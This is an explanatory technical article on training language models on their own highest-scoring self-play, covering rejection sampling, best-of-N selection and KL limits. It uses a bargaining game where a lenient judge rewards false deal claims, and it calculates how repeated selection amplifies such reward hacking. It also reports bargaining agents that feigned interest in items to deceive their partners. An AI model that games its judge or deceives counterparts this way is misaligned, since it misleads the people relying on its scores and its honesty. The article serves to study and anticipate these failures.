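# Training language models on their own highest-scoring self-play: rejection sampling, DPO and drift toward exploits

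## How a model is trained on its own best-scoring games

In self-training, a language model generates the material for its own further training. In one common form, the model plays a game or holds a conversation, often with a copy of itself, and a judge scores each attempt. Developers then train the model on the highest-scoring attempts and let the new version play again. They use this method mostly because good human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and a model can produce thousands of attempts without them. However, repeating the process pushes the model toward whatever scores highly, which is not always what the developers intended.

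One example is the bargaining game in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), where two players chat about how to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, adding up to 10. Once one player ends the chat, each separately states the agreed split. If their statements conflict, both score zero.

A language model in this game is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next message or action a probability based on everything so far. Because messages and actions are drawn at random from these probabilities, the same model will usually produce two different conversations from the same starting point. A *trajectory* is the full record of one game, from the first message to the final score. The *judge* is whatever assigns the *score*. In this game it can be a short program; elsewhere it may be a person, another language model,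 or a *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The score stands in for an *intended goal*, in this case an agent that bargains well with people. In *self-play*, the other player is a copy of the same model. A *scripted agent* is a player whose behaviour comes from a fixed program or prompt and does not change with training.

*Fine-tuning* means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It adjusts the model's internal weights so that those texts become more probable, and texts that resemble them tend to become more probable too. *KL divergence* measures how far this has moved the policy from an older, frozen version, the *reference model*. One takes outputs of the new policy, compares how probable each is now with how probable it was under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios:

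$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the new policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a model used to open half its games with a greeting and now opens 90% of them with one, and nothing else has changed, the divergence is about 0.37. A behaviour that rises from 1 game in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds only about 0.014. Rare behaviours have little effect on an average over all outputs, and exploits usually start out rare. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score to keep the model near its starting point. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a good deal of research as working out how to use a "KL budget".

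### One round of the loop

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, ran the loop on this same bargaining game with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 trajectories, one from each player's side of each game. The game program scored the trajectories, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on every one that scored above the average. The fine-tuned model then played the next round, for up to ten rounds. Other designs keep only the best attempt at each prompt, or every attempt above a fixed threshold, but the order of play, score, select and train stays the same.

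At the start, the two copies reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games and averaged 0.4 points out of 10. After ten rounds, they agreed in 96.4% of games and averaged 5.8 points. Liao and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to completed deals and very little to shrewder bargaining. We should expect this from selection, because the biggest difference between a high-scoring game and a low-scoring one was whether a deal counted at all. Training on the high-scoring games therefore made the model more likely to produce deals that the judge counted, and it would have done so even if the judge had been counting them wrongly.

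*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) lists as an advantage of training in separate rounds that developers can easily inspect the data for reward hacking, the usual name for high scores without the intended quality. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement partly by the absence of ongoing human annotation or correction. The pause between rounds still allows an inspection, but in a fully automated loop there is no person to carry it out.

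### From board games to language models

The idea became well known through board games. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned at first from databases of games, and that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play. In AlphaGo Zero, the best player so far generated the training games, and a newly trained player replaced it only after beating it by a margin of 55%. The next program, AlphaZero, dropped that contest and continually updated a single network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, was given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

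Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named this pattern *expert iteration* in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, plays the board game Hex against itself. A slow expert, which searches through many possible continuations, finds better moves at positions from those games. The apprentice trains to imitate these moves, then guides the expert's next search. Their final search player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

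Inspired by expert iteration, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on its own written reasoning in *STaR*. The model answered questions step by step. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times its size. The filter is based on their stated assumption that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better reasoning, but with five options per question, a random guess would also pass one time in five.

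Even an automatic check that never misjudges an answer can reveal little about how the model reached it. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sample many solutions to a mathematics or programming problem and keep those that such a check marks as correct. In preliminary tests, they also tried a technique from *STaR*, showing the model the right answer and asking it for a justification. This produced substantially more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

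Open-ended chat has no answer key. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of the same name, describes five successive versions. For each prompt, the largest model wrote several answers, a reward model picked the best, and the developers fine-tuned on those answers. Up to the fourth version, they used no other reinforcement method. The third version, which learned only from samples of the second, had more trouble than its predecessors with rhyming lines in poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. This is an early case of a skill declining because selection did not protect it, though not of a model learning an exploit.

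Language models can use the same training loop as board games, but they lack an exact judge. The rules of chess score a finished game as a win, a draw or a loss, and winning is also what the designers want, so no winning line of play, however odd, can be a judging error. For language models, Lambert notes, a learned model of human preferences replaces a reward that used to be a fixed part of the environment. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the answer people preferred in 63% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and in 81% of the pairs where people had called one answer significantly better. A reward model that accurate is useful on average, but the highest-scoring answers include both really good ones and ones it overrates.

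Meta's developers cited Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They compared their reward model's scores with those of a second, more general reward model and found that the two had not diverged. Still, the Llama model's margin over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta's own reward model was.

The language version also lacks search. In expert iteration, the expert looks ahead and can find moves the apprentice would almost never play. Singh and colleagues note that their method replaces this search with plain sampling. A round of training can therefore only make the model do more often what it already does occasionally, whether that is a skill or an exploit. The theoretical guarantees don't apply either, because they cover certain two-player zero-sum games.

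### What an exploit can target

An *exploit* is a strategy that earns a high score through a flaw and does not serve the intended goal. The flaw can be in the judge, the environment's rules or the partner, and it is important to know which because fixing one does not fix the others.

Automatic measures of translation quality can be flawed judges, as Gulcehre and colleagues found when they trained translation models against them. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples from the model as it changes rather than in separate rounds. PPO could quickly learn to exploit weaknesses in two of the measures, so that scores rose while the translations got worse. They mention this in a footnote without figures, so the severity of the problem is unclear.

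If the rules are flawed, the outcome can be wrong even when the judge works perfectly. Suppose the program that runs the bargaining game did not check the players' claims against the pool, and accepted a split that gave one player four books when the pool held only three. The judge would add up the points correctly, but for a split that the game's designers never meant to allow.

A model can learn to exploit a weak training partner even when the judge and rules are sound. Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent against a frozen model that imitated human bargainers and was, by their own account, too willing to compromise. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against this partner, compared with 5.4 for an agent without the extra training. Most of this advantage was specific to that partner. Against people, the trained agent averaged 4.3 points, slightly below the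 other agent's 4.7, and reached a deal in only 67% of games, compared with 77%. When people did agree to a deal, the trained agent earned slightly more from it, 6.4 points compared with 6.2.

Whether an unexpected strategy is an exploit depends on what the designers want. The same experiments produced agents that feigned interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" those items later, though nobody had designed them to do this. That is an ordinary bluff and a sign of skill if the agent is only meant to win points, but an exploit if it is meant to bargain honestly for a customer, because the score then rewards deception that the designers did not want. You can't tell which it is from the trajectory alone. One workable test is whether the designers would still want to award the points after seeing exactly how the agent earned them. The test only works if they have decided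 what they want, and often they have not until such a case turns up.

Training a model on its highest-scoring games does not always make it more deceptive. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, GPT-4 checked the players' messages for lies about point values, impossible proposals and contradictions of what the players had just agreed. In the standard game, the share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% over the rounds. This was probably largely because the judge compared two independent proposals and gave no points if they didn't match, so confusion and false claims lowered scores.

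### A judge that takes a player's word

The same game of books, hats and balls could use a simpler judge that skips that comparison. If a player's closing message reports a deal, this judge assumes the deal happened and awards the player the value of the items it claims to have received. The rules and the partner are sound, so the only flaw is in the judge. The intended goal is still a real agreement on good terms, which makes it easy to distinguish an exploit from a strategy here. A player that claims every item in a deal that never happened scores the full 10 points but has failed at the task.

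Suppose the starting policy makes a false claim in its closing message in 1 of every 1,000 trajectories. This rate is assumed, not measured, but it is modest for a model as error-prone as GPT-3.5 was before training. The model need not intend to deceive, since it can write the same message after losing track of the conversation. In a round of 500 games and 1,000 trajectories, the expected number of false claims is one, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%. A trajectory with a false claim gets the highest score the game allows, so it beats the average however well or badly the honest players do, and it enters the training set alongside the best real deals.

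## Rejection sampling: keep the best trajectories and imitate them

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce whatever passed the selection, so the false claim becomes an example to copy. The method is also called filtered behaviour cloning or expert iteration, though the original expert iteration also included a search for better moves. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a convenient distribution and discarding the draws that fail a test, so that the rest follow the target distribution. Lambert maps this onto language models, with the current model supplying the draws, a reward model testing them, and the distribution of good answers as the target.

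One round goes as follows:

1. The developers choose a set of prompts or, in a game, starting positions.
2. The current policy makes several attempts at each one. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical, at a sampling temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature sets how far the sampling strays from the most probable wording. Near zero, the attempts would be almost identical and there would be little to choose between.
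3. The judge scores every attempt, and a selection rule determines which ones to keep.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the kept attempts, with the same loss they would use for demonstrations written by people.

That loss is the negative log-likelihood of the kept trajectories:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{\tau \in K}\sum_{t=1}^{T_\tau} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $K$ is the set of kept trajectories, $T_\tau$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the player wrote in trajectory $\tau$, $a_t$ is the token it wrote at step $t$, $h_t$ is everything that came before that token, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to its trajectory's total, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which makes these tokens more probable in these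 contexts. The sum normally covers only what the trained player wrote, and the other player's messages are part of the context $h_t$.

The score determines only which trajectories enter $K$. It does not appear in this formula, so a kept deal worth 6 points counts as much as one worth 10. The formula also has no KL divergence term. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training autonomous agents, uses the same loss and notes that this loss limits divergence only implicitly, through the number of training rounds.

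### Choosing what to keep

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at each of three starting positions in the bargaining game, and the judge accepts each player's report of the outcome without checking it. In these invented scores, an asterisk marks a false claim.

| | Position A | Position B | Position C | False claim's share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 8, 7, 6, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 10*, 3, 2, 0 | |
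| Fixed threshold of 6 | 8, 7, 6 | none | 10* | 1 in 4 |
| Above the round's average (3.75) | 8, 7, 6 | 5, 4 | 10* | 1 in 6 |
| Top quarter of all attempts | 8, 7 | none | 10* | 1 in 3 |
| Best of four per position | 8 | 5 | 10* | 1 in 3 |

All four rules keep the false claim. Stricter selection removes more of the mediocre honest deals, so the false claim makes up a larger share of what remains.

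The fixed threshold and the top quarter leave out position B, so the model gets no examples of how to play from a difficult start. Best-of-N (here, N = 4) keeps one attempt per position, which gives every position the same weight but means keeping a poor attempt when there is nothing better. If an honest attempt at position C had scored 9, the other three rules would have kept it alongside the false claim, but best-of-N would still have discarded it.

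A rule based on the average becomes stricter as the policy improves. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, a deal worth a single point would pass at the start, but after ten rounds a deal had to be worth about 6. A fixed threshold lets through a growing share of attempts as the policy improves. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the original ReST generates one set of samples and trains on it several times, raising the threshold each time. With scores of only 0 or 1, raising the threshold changes nothing, since every threshold in between keeps the same samples. Singh and colleagues describe RAFT (reward ranked fine-tuning) as keeping the highest-scoring sample for each prompt and working through the prompts in small batches. *STaR* took the model's most probable answer to each question, with no random sampling.

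Singh and colleagues also limited how much any one problem could contribute. They drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, but kept at most 10 correct ones per problem. Otherwise, easy problems would have filled most of the training set. A cap like this would also limit the influence of any single prompt where an exploit works every time.

### Why this counts as reinforcement learning

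Fine-tuning on selected text looks like ordinary supervised learning, but here the model wrote the text itself and the score determined which of it to learn from. Reinforcement learning aims to raise the expected score of the policy's own trajectories, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)]$, where $R(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from 1992, samples a trajectory and moves the model's weights in the direction

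$$R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction that raises the log-probability of the trajectory $\tau$ fastest. A policy-gradient update multiplies this gradient by the trajectory's score. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, only wins change the weights, and they do so exactly as imitation would. The first training step on freshly sampled winners is therefore a policy-gradient step without negative examples.

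After that step, the model has changed, but the training data still come from its older version. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write the objective for this situation as

$$J_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi) = \sum_{\tau \in T^+} \mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\log \pi(\tau)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the data and $T^+$ is the set of trajectories with positive scores. Plain rejection sampling is the special case in which every kept trajectory has a weight of 1. If developers used the actual scores as weights, the 10-point false claim would have twice the influence of an honest 5-point deal.

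This objective has a ceiling because a log-probability cannot rise above zero, and the ceiling keeps training stable. Le Roux and colleagues show that simply adding the losing trajectories with a score of −1 removes it. Training can then improve the objective without limit by pushing the probability of a losing trajectory toward zero, and the model eventually breaks down. Leaving out the losers avoids this but wastes the compute spent generating them. It also keeps the policy closer to $\mu$, so the developers have to sample again sooner. DPO, covered in a later section, uses the losers.

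Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe fine-tuning on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. One way to see this starts from the fact that any positive number is at least as large as one plus its natural logarithm. Applying this to the ratio of new to old probabilities, with scores that are never negative, gives

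$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}R(\tau)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\right)R(\tau)\right]$$

The right-hand side is $J_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ plus terms that do not depend on the new policy. The two sides are equal when the policies are identical, but the gap between them can grow as the new policy changes. Old winning trajectories can therefore become a worse guide to the expected score as training on them continues, which is a good reason to generate new ones.

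Singh and colleagues derive the same procedure, which they call ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is unobserved. They treat success as an event that is more likely when the score is high, and the model's output as the unobserved part. The expectation step reweights the old policy's outputs by their chance of success, which for 0/1 scores means discarding the failures. The maximisation step fits the model to the reweighted outputs. If both steps were carried out exactly, no round would reduce a certain lower bound on the log-probability of success. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves a related result for policy gradients, which with 0/1 rewards also amount to alternating between rejection sampling and fitting the policy to the accepted samples.

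Success here means success according to the judge. Suppose the judge gives only 0 or 1, and that out of 1,000 trajectories, 99 win honestly, one wins through a false claim and 900 fail. The false claim makes up 1% of the winners, so a model that matched the winners perfectly would make false claims ten times as often as before. It would also win honestly ten times as often. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that the rejection sampling loss pulls the model toward exactly this distribution of winners. The loss minimises a KL divergence that averages over the kept trajectories instead of the new policy's outputs, so it penalises the model for giving a low probability to any kept trajectory, however rare. Fine-tuning usually falls short of a perfect match in practice, but it pushes the model toward rare winners as well as common ones.

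Although the loss has no KL term, the selection rule limits how far the target for a single round can be from the current policy. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which applies these methods to diffusion models, a family best known for generating images, starts from a textbook rule that keeps a sample with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right)$$

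where $r$ is its score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible score. In the ten-point game with $\alpha = 1$, this keeps every 10, about 14% of the 8s and fewer than 1% of the 5s. The kept samples follow exactly the policy that best balances the expected score against KL divergence from the starting policy, with $\alpha$ as the price of divergence. When $\alpha$ is small, the rule discards nearly everything, so practitioners use rules such as best-of-N. The paper proves that these strike the same kind of balance for a reshaped version of the score. In best-of-N only the ranking matters, so a false claim that comes first gains nothing from winning by a large margin. The limit applies to one round, and the next round starts from the new policy.

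The weight of a single success also depends on how developers average over prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyse a variant of REINFORCE that averages the gradient over the correct answers to each prompt separately. Plain REINFORCE maximises the probability of success, while this variant approximately maximises its logarithm, which gives extra weight to prompts where the model rarely succeeds. With 16 attempts per prompt, a single success on a hard prompt counts as much as 16 successes on an easy one combined. This helps with hard tasks, but an exploit is also most likely to be the only attempt that scores on those tasks. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain probability. The same policy maximises both, by putting all its probability on answers labelled correct, however they earned the label.

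### Imitating the whole trajectory

Rejection sampling does not solve *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which tokens contributed to a score. A bargaining game might run to 300 tokens and end with a single score, and every token in a kept trajectory has the same weight in the loss. If the player greeted its partner, miscounted the hats, but got lucky and closed a good deal, fine-tuning makes the greeting and the miscount more likely, along with the winning offer.

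Much of this cancels out over many trajectories. Miscounts usually cost points, so they are rarer in the kept games than in all games, and a model trained on the kept games should miscount less. A habit that doesn't affect the score, such as the greeting, should stay about as common as before, though chance can still shift it. If 20% of games open with a greeting and the developers keep 50 games, the share among those 50 will be below 14% or above 26% about one time in five. If the model learns the shifted rate, the next round starts from that rate.

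Keeping the highest-scoring games also selects for the reasoning behind an exploit, because that reasoning appears in the same games as the high score. Suppose that before its closing message, the player wrote a private note saying that its partner had not objected and that silence amounts to agreement. If notes like this tend to precede false claims that raise the score, they will be more common in the kept games than in all games. Training then reinforces the justification as well as the claim, and the model could use that justification in situations where the original exploit is unavailable.

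Some developers clean up trajectories before training on them. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate a computer through its screen and command line. They note that even successful runs can contain redundant actions, repeated observations and wordy reasoning. When a run fails or wastes steps, a second model, normally a stronger one, looks for the earliest step where the run went wrong. The system restores the computer to a saved state from before that step, and the agent tries again with feedback on the problem. Only the most efficient successful branch enters the training set.

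On tasks that combined 20 elementary operations in one application, 83.7% of runs succeeded with this method, compared with 31.5% when the agent had the same number of retries but had to start over after each failure. The method produces more successful trajectories with fewer wasted steps, but it gives less protection against exploits, because a shortcut that wrongly passes the automatic check also counts as successful and efficient.

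### From one round to the next

After each round, developers can either train the latest model further or train the original model on the new data. Singh and colleagues always return to the original model, to limit overfitting to the task and drift from the base model. They note that the original ReST did not. Yu and colleagues also begin every round of fine-tuning from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, to avoid "optimization drift". Restarting undoes the changes to the weights, but the latest policy still generates the new training data, which will include any exploit that the policy often uses and the judge rewards. A later section covers the evidence on whether restarting helps.

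Developers also choose whether to train on only the newest trajectories or pool them with earlier ones. Singh and colleagues generate a fresh set each round. Yu and colleagues add trajectories to a growing pool, from 63,000 tasks in the first round, 38,000 in the second and 14,000 in the third. Pooling keeps examples of older skills, but it also keeps any earlier exploits that nobody has removed.

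Several rounds can achieve more than one large round. Singh and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with the largest Google PaLM 2 model they used. One round with three times the usual number of solutions per problem gave an accuracy of 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. They ran the comparison only once, so the smaller of these differences could be noise. On programming problems, a second round lowered test scores even though training scores kept improving. They suspect overfitting, since they had only about a third as many programming problems as mathematics problems. Training scores can therefore rise while test performance falls, even when the model has not found an exploit.

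Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is an early large-scale example of these choices. Meta trained even the smaller chat models on selected answers from the largest, which had 70 billion parameters. In each round it used the best reward model available. It also kept collecting human comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the answers no longer resemble those it was trained on.

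The Meta team compared the best reward-model score among several samples with the median. The best score rose with the number of samples while the median stayed flat, and the team interpreted the gap as the potential gain from rejection sampling. However, part of the gap may come from answers the reward model scores too highly, and drawing more samples makes finding one more likely.

The developers read the third version's output and noticed that it had trouble with rhyming, so they pooled top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to keep the model from forgetting such skills. They report considerable improvement but give no figures. After the fourth version, they also ran PPO on the model from rejection sampling before sampling from it again. PPO draws one answer per prompt from a policy that changes with every step, whereas rejection sampling draws many answers from a policy that stays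 fixed for the round. The developers note that this difference matters less when the rounds repeat.

### A 2026 pipeline

Developers still combine the two methods. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots, describes rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the developers train an already fine-tuned model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question (16 in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They then use the resulting model, which reasons well, to generate data for a fresh model instead of training it further.

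The reasoning model makes four attempts at each question, and the attempts go through three filters. First, the final answer must score above a threshold that depends on the type of task. Another language model then checks that the reasoning is coherent, does not repeat itself and refers to what is actually in the image. Finally, the developers favour questions on which the retained attempts agree, since agreement suggests the answer was not a lucky guess. About a million examples remain. The second filter addresses part of the credit assignment problem, because it rejects correct answers with poor reasoning. However, it also adds another judge that a model could learn to exploit. The agreement filter can catch an exploit that appears in only one of the four attempts, but it will miss one that has become common enough to appear in all four, because those attempts will agree.

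The developers then return to the clean pre-trained checkpoint and fine-tune it on these examples, together with questions that have direct answers and no written reasoning. They don't train directly on the first-stage trajectories because, they say, those trajectories mix correct and spurious reasoning and reflect the narrow range of behaviour that a model has at the end of reinforcement learning. They found one round of this cycle sufficient.

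In the second stage of reinforcement learning, the developers train two specialist copies of the new model. One learns from graded scores, such as how close a predicted point is to the right place, and the other mostly from all-or-nothing scores, such as those for multiple-choice questions. They then merge the two into a single model, which averaged 65.6 over 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for a smaller model of the previous generation. The new model also has a different underlying language model and more training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from rejection sampling.

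## How repeated selection multiplies a rare exploit

A rare exploit usually stays rare after one round of selection, but each round starts from the policy that the previous one produced, so the increases multiply. We can calculate the growth rate for an ideal learner that reproduces the selected trajectories in exactly the same proportions as the training set. Real models only approximate this, but we can compare them with the formulas for the ideal case.

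### Growth under a threshold

In the bargaining game where the judge believes each player's report, suppose again that 1 in 1,000 trajectories contains a false claim, and that a threshold accepts 90% of these but only 20% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 trajectories, 10 contain a false claim and 9 of these pass, along with 1,998 of the 9,990 honest ones. False claims now appear in 9 of 2,007 training examples, or 0.45%.

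In general, let $p_t$ be the exploit's share of all trajectories after $t$ rounds, and let $a_E$ and $a_H$ be the acceptance rates for the exploit and for honest play. Each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{a_E}{a_H}\right)^t$$

Here the ratio is 4.5, so the false claim's share rises to about 8% after three rounds and 65% after five. Without selection, the ratio would be 1 and the share would change only by chance. The corresponding calculation for DPO is in a later section.

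The formula assumes that both acceptance rates stay constant. This is plausible when each result depends partly on luck that the model can't copy, such as the starting position or the partner's replies. If the score depended only on the player's own messages, every honest trajectory that passed in the first round would pass again in the second, so the ratio would fall to 1 and the false claim would stay at 0.45%. With a fixed threshold, an exploit keeps growing only if it passes more reliably than honest play.

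Honest play also tends to improve. If its acceptance rate rose from 20% to 60% in equal steps over the five rounds, the false claim would reach 7.6% instead of 65%. This improvement would hold the exploit back less under the above-average rule, because the bar for acceptance rises as honest play improves.

### Growth under best-of-N

Under best-of-N, suppose that a false claim outscores every honest attempt. It then wins a starting position whenever at least one of the N attempts contains it. The chance that none does is $(1-p)^N$, so this is the share of the training set that remains honest. The next round raises that share to the power N again, and after $t$ rounds the exploit's share is

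$$p_t = 1-(1-p_0)^{N^t}$$

The table compares this rule at N = 16 with the threshold. The last two columns are based on the assumption that every honest deal is worth 6 points and that a false claim scores 10 but is worth nothing.

| Rounds | False claims, threshold | False claims, best-of-16 | Average score, best-of-16 | Average real value, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
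| 1 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 22.6% | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8.4% | 98.3% | 9.9 | 0.1 |

*Over-optimisation* means that the score rises while performance on the intended goal falls. In this example it begins in the first round, but a loss of 0.1 points would be hard to notice, especially if honest play was improving at the same time. By the third round, the score is high enough that it could be mistaken for a breakthrough.

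Three rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as one round of best-of-4096, because 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096. It works like a knockout tournament, where the winner of the second round has beaten 15 opponents who had each beaten 15 others. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state the general rule in *BOND* and use it to train models at Google DeepMind. They repeat best-of-N with a small N because sampling thousands of attempts per prompt would take too much compute, whereas three rounds of best-of-16 need only 48. They also warn that too large an N eventually causes over-optimisation. Repeated selection amplifies exploits as efficiently as skills, and developers who never draw more than 16 attempts per prompt in a round may not realise how large their effective N has become.

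Making an exploit a hundred times rarer delays it by only two or three rounds, provided that it still turns up in the samples. If 1 trajectory in 100,000 contained a false claim, rather than 1 in 1,000, the ideal learner would reach 48% after four rounds of best-of-16 and nearly 100% after five. Under the threshold, the false claim would take eight rounds instead of five to pass 50%.

### How far the policy moves

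Best-of-N also limits the KL divergence from the original policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the divergence is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives about 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for best-of-16 and 7.3 nats for best-of-4096, the equivalent of three such rounds. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when every individual output is very improbable, as with long conversations, but it can be far too high when a few outputs are common. For example, if a model gives one of two equally likely answers and the judge prefers one of them, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

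In the bargaining example, the rise in false claims from 0.1% to 98.3% accounts for 6.7 nats by itself, so the total after three rounds is between 6.7 and 7.3. After the first round, when false claims are still rare, they account for only about 0.03 nats out of a possible 1.8. The upper bound depends only on n, so it is the same whether or not the highest-scoring outputs are honest.

### Soft selection and where it ends

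The best attempt doesn't always win in practice. People choosing between answers are inconsistent, for example. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a softer rule. The model produces K candidates, and the judge picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. The model then trains on the picks, and the cycle repeats. With very many candidates, one round multiplies the probability of each output $x$ by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After $t$ rounds,

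$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

This has the same form as a standard result in reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Repeating the loop for $t$ rounds is therefore equivalent to maximising the score with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1/t$, measured from the original model. Developers can hold an explicit penalty at a chosen strength, but the loop's implied penalty weakens automatically, falling to half its first-round value after two rounds and a tenth after ten.

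If an exploit scores 2 points more than honest play, each round of soft selection multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of samples reaches 75% after four rounds. This growth depends on the size of the score gap, whereas best-of-N selection depends only on how the samples rank.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the improvement in each round depends on how much the scores vary. If $r_*$ is the highest score that the first model can reach, then

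$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The score therefore keeps rising until no variation is left. This suggests that exploits matter more late in training. Once the model reliably closes deals and most honest games score about the same, much of the remaining variation may come from the difference between honest play and an exploit, so selection has little else to act on.

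In the limit, only outputs with the highest possible score survive, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the first model. Suppose 3 in 1,000 of the first model's trajectories end in an honest deal worth 10 points, and 1 in 1,000 end in a false claim worth 10. The loop would end with 75% honest deals and 25% false claims. If the judge gave the false claims even slightly more than 10, they would eventually make up all of the outputs.

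Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove a general version of this in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. As long as the first model produces some outputs that score just below the maximum, an arbitrarily small error in the score can lead to a final policy that shares no outputs with the correct one. If the loop runs for long, a small error at the very top of the scale can therefore decide the outcome, even with an accurate judge.

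Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator. In each round it produced 50,000 small pictures, and the researchers kept 2,500 using scores from an image classifier. When the score was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then used a score that seemed neutral, the classifier's confidence in the most likely of the ten classes for each picture. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of object than others. This second result is closer to the typical exploit, since the score was not meant to favour any class.

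### Mixing in data from the original model

One way to weaken the feedback is to train each round partly on outputs of the original model. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data comes from there and the rest from best-of-N, the exploit's share becomes

$$p_{t+1} = \alpha\,p_0 + (1-\alpha)\left[1-(1-p_t)^N\right]$$

If half the data in the best-of-16 example comes from the original model, the share of games ending in a false claim rises to 0.8%, 6.4% and 32.7% over the first three rounds, then levels off near 50% instead of approaching 100%. By then almost every group of 16 attempts contains a false claim, so nearly all the selected games end in one, while nearly all the games from the original model are honest.

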